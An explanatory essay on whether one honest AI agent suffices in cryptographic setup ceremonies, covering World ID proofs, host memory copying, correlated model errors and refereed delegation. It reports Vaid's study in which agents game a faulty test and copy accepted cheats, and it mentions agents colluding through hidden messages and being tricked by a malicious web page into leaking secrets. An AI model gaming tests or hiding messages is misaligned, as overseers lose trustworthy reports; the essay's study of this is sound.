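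Zakura considered the danger remote. Extrapolating from a recent factoring record, it estimated that breaking Sapling's curve, BLS12-381, would cost about $100 sextillion, and at least $1 trillion even if someone found a method a billion times faster. Ten days later, Buterin said that a government might be able to break the same curve. His lower estimate for BN254, a different curve, would imply a speed-up of about a trillion times, more than Zakura allowed for.

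Zakura also wants a plan for freezing Sapling if the threat becomes credible. Owners wouldn't have to lose their coins in a freeze. Their keys and note commitments don't rely on pairings, so they could later claim their money with a different kind of proof. Zcash has this option because its users can agree to change the network's rules, whereas nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts.

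## When is one honest party enough among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as running code or sending messages. An agent that accepts proofs whose parameters came from a ceremony relies on at least one of the people who contributed having been honest. If the agent contributes to a ceremony itself, others rely on its honesty, which is harder to establish than a person's.

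### What stands behind an agent's credentials

The company World scans people's irises and issues a credential, World ID, which proves that its holder is a unique human without revealing who they are. Its AgentKit lets AI agents carry proof that a verified human backs them. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that nearly 18 million people have been verified. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has since begun offering such checks to banks.

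An online shop's agent might demand this credential to limit each customer to one free trial. L2BEAT's *Worldcoin Semaphore* traces the proofs behind an earlier version of World ID. Each proof shows that someone is on a list of verified people without revealing which entry is theirs. The proofs use Groth's system, so the shop's agent would depend on seven things:

| Link | What has to go right | What can an outsider check? |
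|---|---|---|
| Registration | The scanner and the duplicate check recognise a new, real person | Very little |
| List of members | The program that updates the list proves its changes under sound parameters | The proofs, but not whether their setup secret leaked |
| Phase 1 | At least one Perpetual Powers of Tau contributor was honest | The chain of contributions, but not erasure |
| Phase 2 | At least one contributor for this circuit was honest | The chain of contributions, but not erasure |
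| Circuit | The compiled equations match the public source code | L2BEAT could not reproduce this step |
| Verification key | The key on the blockchain came from the setup | Yes, L2BEAT confirmed it |
| Curve | Nobody can compute discrete logarithms on BN254 | No |

L2BEAT couldn't reproduce the circuit file because the compiler version the developers used produces a different file each time. The duplicate check also involves another company, TACEO. Its network compares a new iris with the registered ones while the data stays encrypted, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026).

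The list of members needs its own setup because a program batches additions and removals and proves each batch with Groth's system. World published a tool for the setup ceremony. According to its manual, *semaphore mtb setup*, the tool omits the random beacon because Kohlweiss and colleagues had proved that ceremonies don't need one.

One honest contributor is enough within each phase, but all seven links have to hold. If each held with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chain would hold with only about 93% probability. More contributors would strengthen only the ceremony links. Someone who learned the phase 2 secret could create as many fake humans as they liked, and the shop's agent would mistake them for new customers. The Ethereum Foundation's warning about BN254, as Abrams reported it, concerned privacy services such as Tornado Cash, but an attack on the curve would do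 just as much damage to identity proofs that use it.

World has partly moved away from ceremonies. Its ProveKit toolkit, released in September 2026 for proofs about identity documents, needs no trusted setup and is designed for 128 bits of security against quantum computers. But World wants the next version to produce smaller proofs that blockchains can check more cheaply. The Block (2026) reports that World is considering support for Groth's system, which would again require a ceremony.

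The agent's own verifier can also fail. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a flaw in a code library for OpenVM, a system that proves the correct execution of ordinary programs. To save work in pairing checks, the library let the prover supply a correction factor. Only certain numbers are safe as correction factors, and the library didn't check that the prover had used one. A prover could therefore choose the result it wanted and calculate the factor that produced it. An agent that used this library to check one of Groth's proofs could have accepted a forgery even if every participant in the ceremony had been honest. The developers have fixed the flaw.

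Few people verify a ceremony's transcript before making a payment, but an agent can do so routinely because verification may take only seconds.

### Building trust between strangers' agents

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools that let agents negotiate and enforce agreements for their owners. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's founding document, focuses on cryptography and secure hardware. It describes secure hardware as practical today but weaker, and suggests using it when little is at stake. The researchers hope to make progress even with agents that are unintelligent or don't share their owners' goals.

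ARIA has committed nearly £50 million, part of which will pay for an Arena where agents try to complete tasks while hostile agents try to make them break their security rules. ARIA will score agents on both usefulness and security. It first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

One of the funded projects is a Cambridge-led research centre that started with a £2.4 million grant. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) gives the example of a steelmaker that wants to prove its steel is low-carbon. A sample of the steel can't show how much carbon was emitted to generate the electricity used to make it. The company's bank records can show that it bought a lot of renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke. A zero-knowledge proof could combine such records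 and reveal only the conclusion. The company would also have to prove that it wasn't reselling someone else's steel.

The proof is only as reliable as its sources, which Kleppmann says include the bank's digital certificate, trusted sensors and certification bodies. An honest ceremony participant can't correct a false sensor reading. But when sources overlap, one honest source can be enough to expose a lie. For example, if the proof requires meter readings to match the electricity bills, a cheat has to falsify both.

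Kleppmann also wants proofs to build on one another, so that the hydrogen supplier's proof becomes part of the steelmaker's. If the whole supply chain used one structured reference string, anyone who knew its secret could forge a proof at any stage.

ARIA's document also proposes "verifiable forgetting". A borrower could show a lender their financial history and know that the lender's agent had deleted it after the decision. ARIA lists proof of memory erasure among the commitments that agents might be able to make and humans can't. A ceremony would need this proof from an agent that contributed a secret.

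### Can an agent vouch for its own secret?

Messages alone can't prove that someone deleted ordinary data. An AI agent may not even know whether its own secret is gone.

An agent gets its random numbers from the computer that runs it. The owner of that computer, the host, can supply numbers it chose in advance that look random to the agent. The host can also usually recreate the agent's secret by recording the agent's starting state and every input, including the random numbers, and then running the session again.

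The secret can also leak through logs, because the agent's operator or the company that provides the language model may record any number in the model's input or output. Both have good reasons to keep logs, including to catch agents that misbehave. It is therefore better for the agent to start a small separate program that makes the secret, updates the string and erases the secret, so that the model never sees it. The agent then does little more than decide to run the program.

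Even a careful program can't stop the host from copying the computer's memory:

| Time | What the agent does | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Generates the secret 7 | Nothing |
| 10:01 | Updates the string | Saves a copy of the whole memory |
| 10:02 | Erases the 7 and checks that it is gone | Nothing |
| 10:03 | Reports that it has erased the secret | Keeps the copy |

The agent's report is sincere, and its own copy of the 7 is gone. If the host later runs the saved copy, a second agent starts at 10:01 with the 7 still in memory and no reason to think anything is wrong. Neither agent can detect the other by examining itself.

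A person can be deceived in similar ways, but Peter Todd could buy a laptop with cash and drive it across British Columbia. An agent can't leave its host. It could rent another machine for the calculation, but its instructions and the replies would still pass through the first host.

Secure hardware may give outsiders better evidence than the agent itself has that the agent's secret is gone. Outsiders can check the chip's signed report on their own computers, while the agent checks it on a machine that might show it a false result.

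"One honest agent" means an honest combination of model, operator and host. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of keeping the secret safe, all three would do so about 86% of the time. A well-behaved model can't make up for a dishonest host, but if a separate program keeps the secret away from the model, the model may do little harm even when it behaves badly.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

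If a ceremony used agents built on several language models, its organisers might hope that the models would fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how similar models' mistakes are. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
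|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5 points to the agreement rate. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An organiser who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

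These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which doesn't directly measure the risk to a ceremony. A ceremony fails if all the agents fail, even if they fail in different ways. For example, one agent might email its secret while another leaves it in a log.

In a second experiment, which is closer to a ceremony, Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needs only one employer to say yes, just as a ceremony needs only one honest participant. If 20 employers chose independently, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

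Even perfect judges would all reject an unsuitable applicant, which explains some of that gap. But the result shows how wrong the independence formula can be when the judges respond to the same features. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has measured how often today's models leak secrets together.

Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which repeated attempts by a single model varied less than its training data, even when researchers changed the settings that control randomness. This is another reason not to ask a model to make up a secret number.

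### Can one agent's cheating spread to the others?

Agents can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report that the task was impossible.

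When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A system that needs one honest agent fails if every agent cheats. Four independent agents that each cheat 7% of the time would all cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. If each cheated 94% of the time, all four would cheat in 78% of attempts.

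In one experiment, cheats did harm even when they were rejected. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too. Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of the empty-record group.

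One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4% given the sample size, but adding one such agent to the four would cut the chance that everyone cheats from 78% to 3% or less. But organisers can't easily tell in advance which model will be the exception. Vaid cites another group's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI.

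In some respects, this tells us little about keeping a secret. Vaid's agents had to cheat to pass the test, whereas an honest contribution to a ceremony passes every check, and keeping a copy of the secret brings no benefit by itself. The agents could also see each other's cheats, while a ceremony participant can copy the secret without anyone seeing. All the tasks were programming problems, and about 80% of the agents used the same model. Even within the study, the effect depended on the problem. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem in Vaid's largest experiment, which connected agents in networks of 256.

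The results matter more for rules that nobody enforces, such as the rule that contributors erase their random numbers. A contributor might write in its public notes that it saved these numbers for debugging, and the coordinator would still mark the contribution as valid because the mathematics was correct. Later agents would then see a broken rule alongside an official acceptance, as agents did in Vaid's teams. Vaid didn't test whether agents would copy a contributor that saved its random numbers.

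A ceremony can avoid the problem more easily than a team of programmers, because each contributor needs only the latest string. The organisers can start each agent afresh and hide the other contributors' notes until that agent has finished.

Isolation can't prevent deliberate collusion. ARIA's document warns that agents who learn cryptography might use it to collude against humans, and that agents may be able to hide messages inside innocent-looking ones. A setup secret is only about 256 bits long, so an agent that hid one bit in the wording of each sentence could pass it on in about 256 sentences.

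### Disputes that shrink to a single step

One honest agent can be enough for large calculations too, even when the client can't repeat them. In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed for ordinary programs, the client gives the same job to several workers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power repeats only the first step on which they disagree, as Ethereum does in disputes over an optimistic rollup.

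Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this to training and running neural networks. Consider two workers who train the same model for 8,000 steps and end up with different results:

1. Both send the referee short hashes of their model's state at 20 points, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first hash that differs.
2. Both repeat only the 400 steps before that point and send hashes 20 steps apart.
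3. Both repeat the 20 steps in which they now disagree and send a hash for every step. This identifies the step at which they parted.
4. Both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step, such as a multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee finds the first operation that differs and, if necessary, carries it out.

Each worker has repeated about 420 of the 8,000 steps, or 5%. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

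Honest workers must get exactly the same result for this to work, but they often don't, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since it rounds each sum down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An honest worker could therefore look like a cheat. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. It made a model with a billion parameters about 60% slower on one type of chip, though a smaller chip took almost five times as long to train it.

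A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a second worker, but Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that producing one took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. Refereed delegation usually takes less than ten times as much computation as the job, even with two workers and the slower library. But Arun and colleagues had built their library only for jobs that fit on a single graphics chip, and large models need many chips.

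If every worker returns the same false answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they all return different false answers, the referee exposes all but one, and the client accepts that worker's answer. Arun and colleagues therefore want workers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as workers renting space in the same data centre might.

The workers can all use the same language model because they are all supposed to produce the same result. Only the people and machines that carry out the work need to be independent.

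### Questions that no referee can recompute

Many tasks that people give to agents require judgement, such as choosing the best applicant for a job or deciding whether a contract is fair. If nine agents prefer one applicant and the tenth prefers another, a referee may be able to find where their reasoning diverged, but deciding who was right at that point also takes judgement. Someone has to hold a vote or pick an expert, and a lone honest agent can lose either way.

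Using another language model as the referee doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the answers of others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

For some questions, only one of the possible answers can be checked. An agent can demonstrate that a security flaw exists, for example, but not that there are none. Chaliasos and Pham ran several language models on OpenVM before their specialised AI auditor found the pairing flaw. Those models labelled several findings as critical or high severity, but none was exploitable. The auditor's finding came with a small working attack, so people could quickly see that it was serious.

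One good auditor among ten can be enough to expose a flaw, provided somebody runs the auditor's demonstration of it. If all ten find nothing, the client has to judge how thorough they were, and similar models may all have missed the same flaw.

### Ten agents or four?

A company that wants to rely on a new reference string might have to choose between two groups of contributors. One has ten agents from a single provider, all running its model on its computers. The other has four agents, each with a different developer and host.

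Say that each agent has a 10% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each provider or host also has a 2% chance of a fault that exposes every secret on its computers, for example because it logs them. All the agents use the same ceremony program, which has a 0.5% chance of leaking every secret. The company can also add a contributor of its own, which has a 5% chance of failing separately. These are the chances that every contributor fails:

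| Contributors | Without the company's contributor | With it, using the same program | With it, using independently written software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents from one provider | 2.49% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Four agents with separate developers and hosts | 0.52% | 0.50% | 0.03% |

The four varied agents are almost five times safer than the ten similar ones, and a thousand agents from the same provider would be no safer than ten. The company's own contributor makes a larger difference if it uses separate software. Adding it to the ten similar agents brings their risk below that of the four varied agents alone.

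The figures for the four agents are probably too optimistic, because they hold only if the models share no weaknesses. The agents might all read a malicious web page that tricks them into revealing their secrets. A 1% chance of such an event would raise their risk from 0.52% to about 1.5%.

A company that runs its own contributor also knows more about it than about a stranger's. If the company acts through an AI agent, that agent can contribute from the host it already uses. This adds no new party to trust, because a dishonest host could already make the agent accept a false proof. Anyone else who uses the string has to judge the company's contributor as they would any other.

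### When does the assumption ask for little?

A weak assumption is safe to rely on because it requires little to be true. The assumption that at least one agent is honest is weak under the following conditions, though each is open to a serious objection.

1. One honest agent is enough for the task itself, because an attacker needs every secret or because a cheap check can settle any dispute. But the check may be wrong. In Vaid's experiments, an automatic test acted as the referee, and its one mistake made honest agents fail and cheats pass.

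2. Everyone who relies on the string has contributed to it. Each of them then needs only their own contribution to be honest. A small group of agents could do this in seconds with a short string, but an open market gains new members all the time, and a newcomer's update protects nobody until the others switch to it.

3. At least two contributors have no model developer, operator, host or ceremony program in common. Outsiders can rarely confirm this. One operator can open accounts with four hosts and present four agents as strangers. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that accurate models from different companies share weaknesses that nobody has listed.

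4. A small program makes and erases the secret, and the secret never reaches the model or its logs. A sceptic can reply that the agent then adds nothing, since everything depends on whether the host copied the program's memory. That is largely true, and it means that an observer should count independent hosts, not agents.

5. The agents contribute without seeing what the others did. Copies of one model can still make the same bad choice without any contact, and isolation also prevents honest agents from warning the others. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, so they have to arrive early.

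6. The agents use each string for a short time and for limited sums, so that a leaked secret loses its value quickly. But forged proofs look valid, so the agents may not know that they have been losing money all along. New strings also don't help if the curve itself is weak, as the Ethereum Foundation fears BN254 is.
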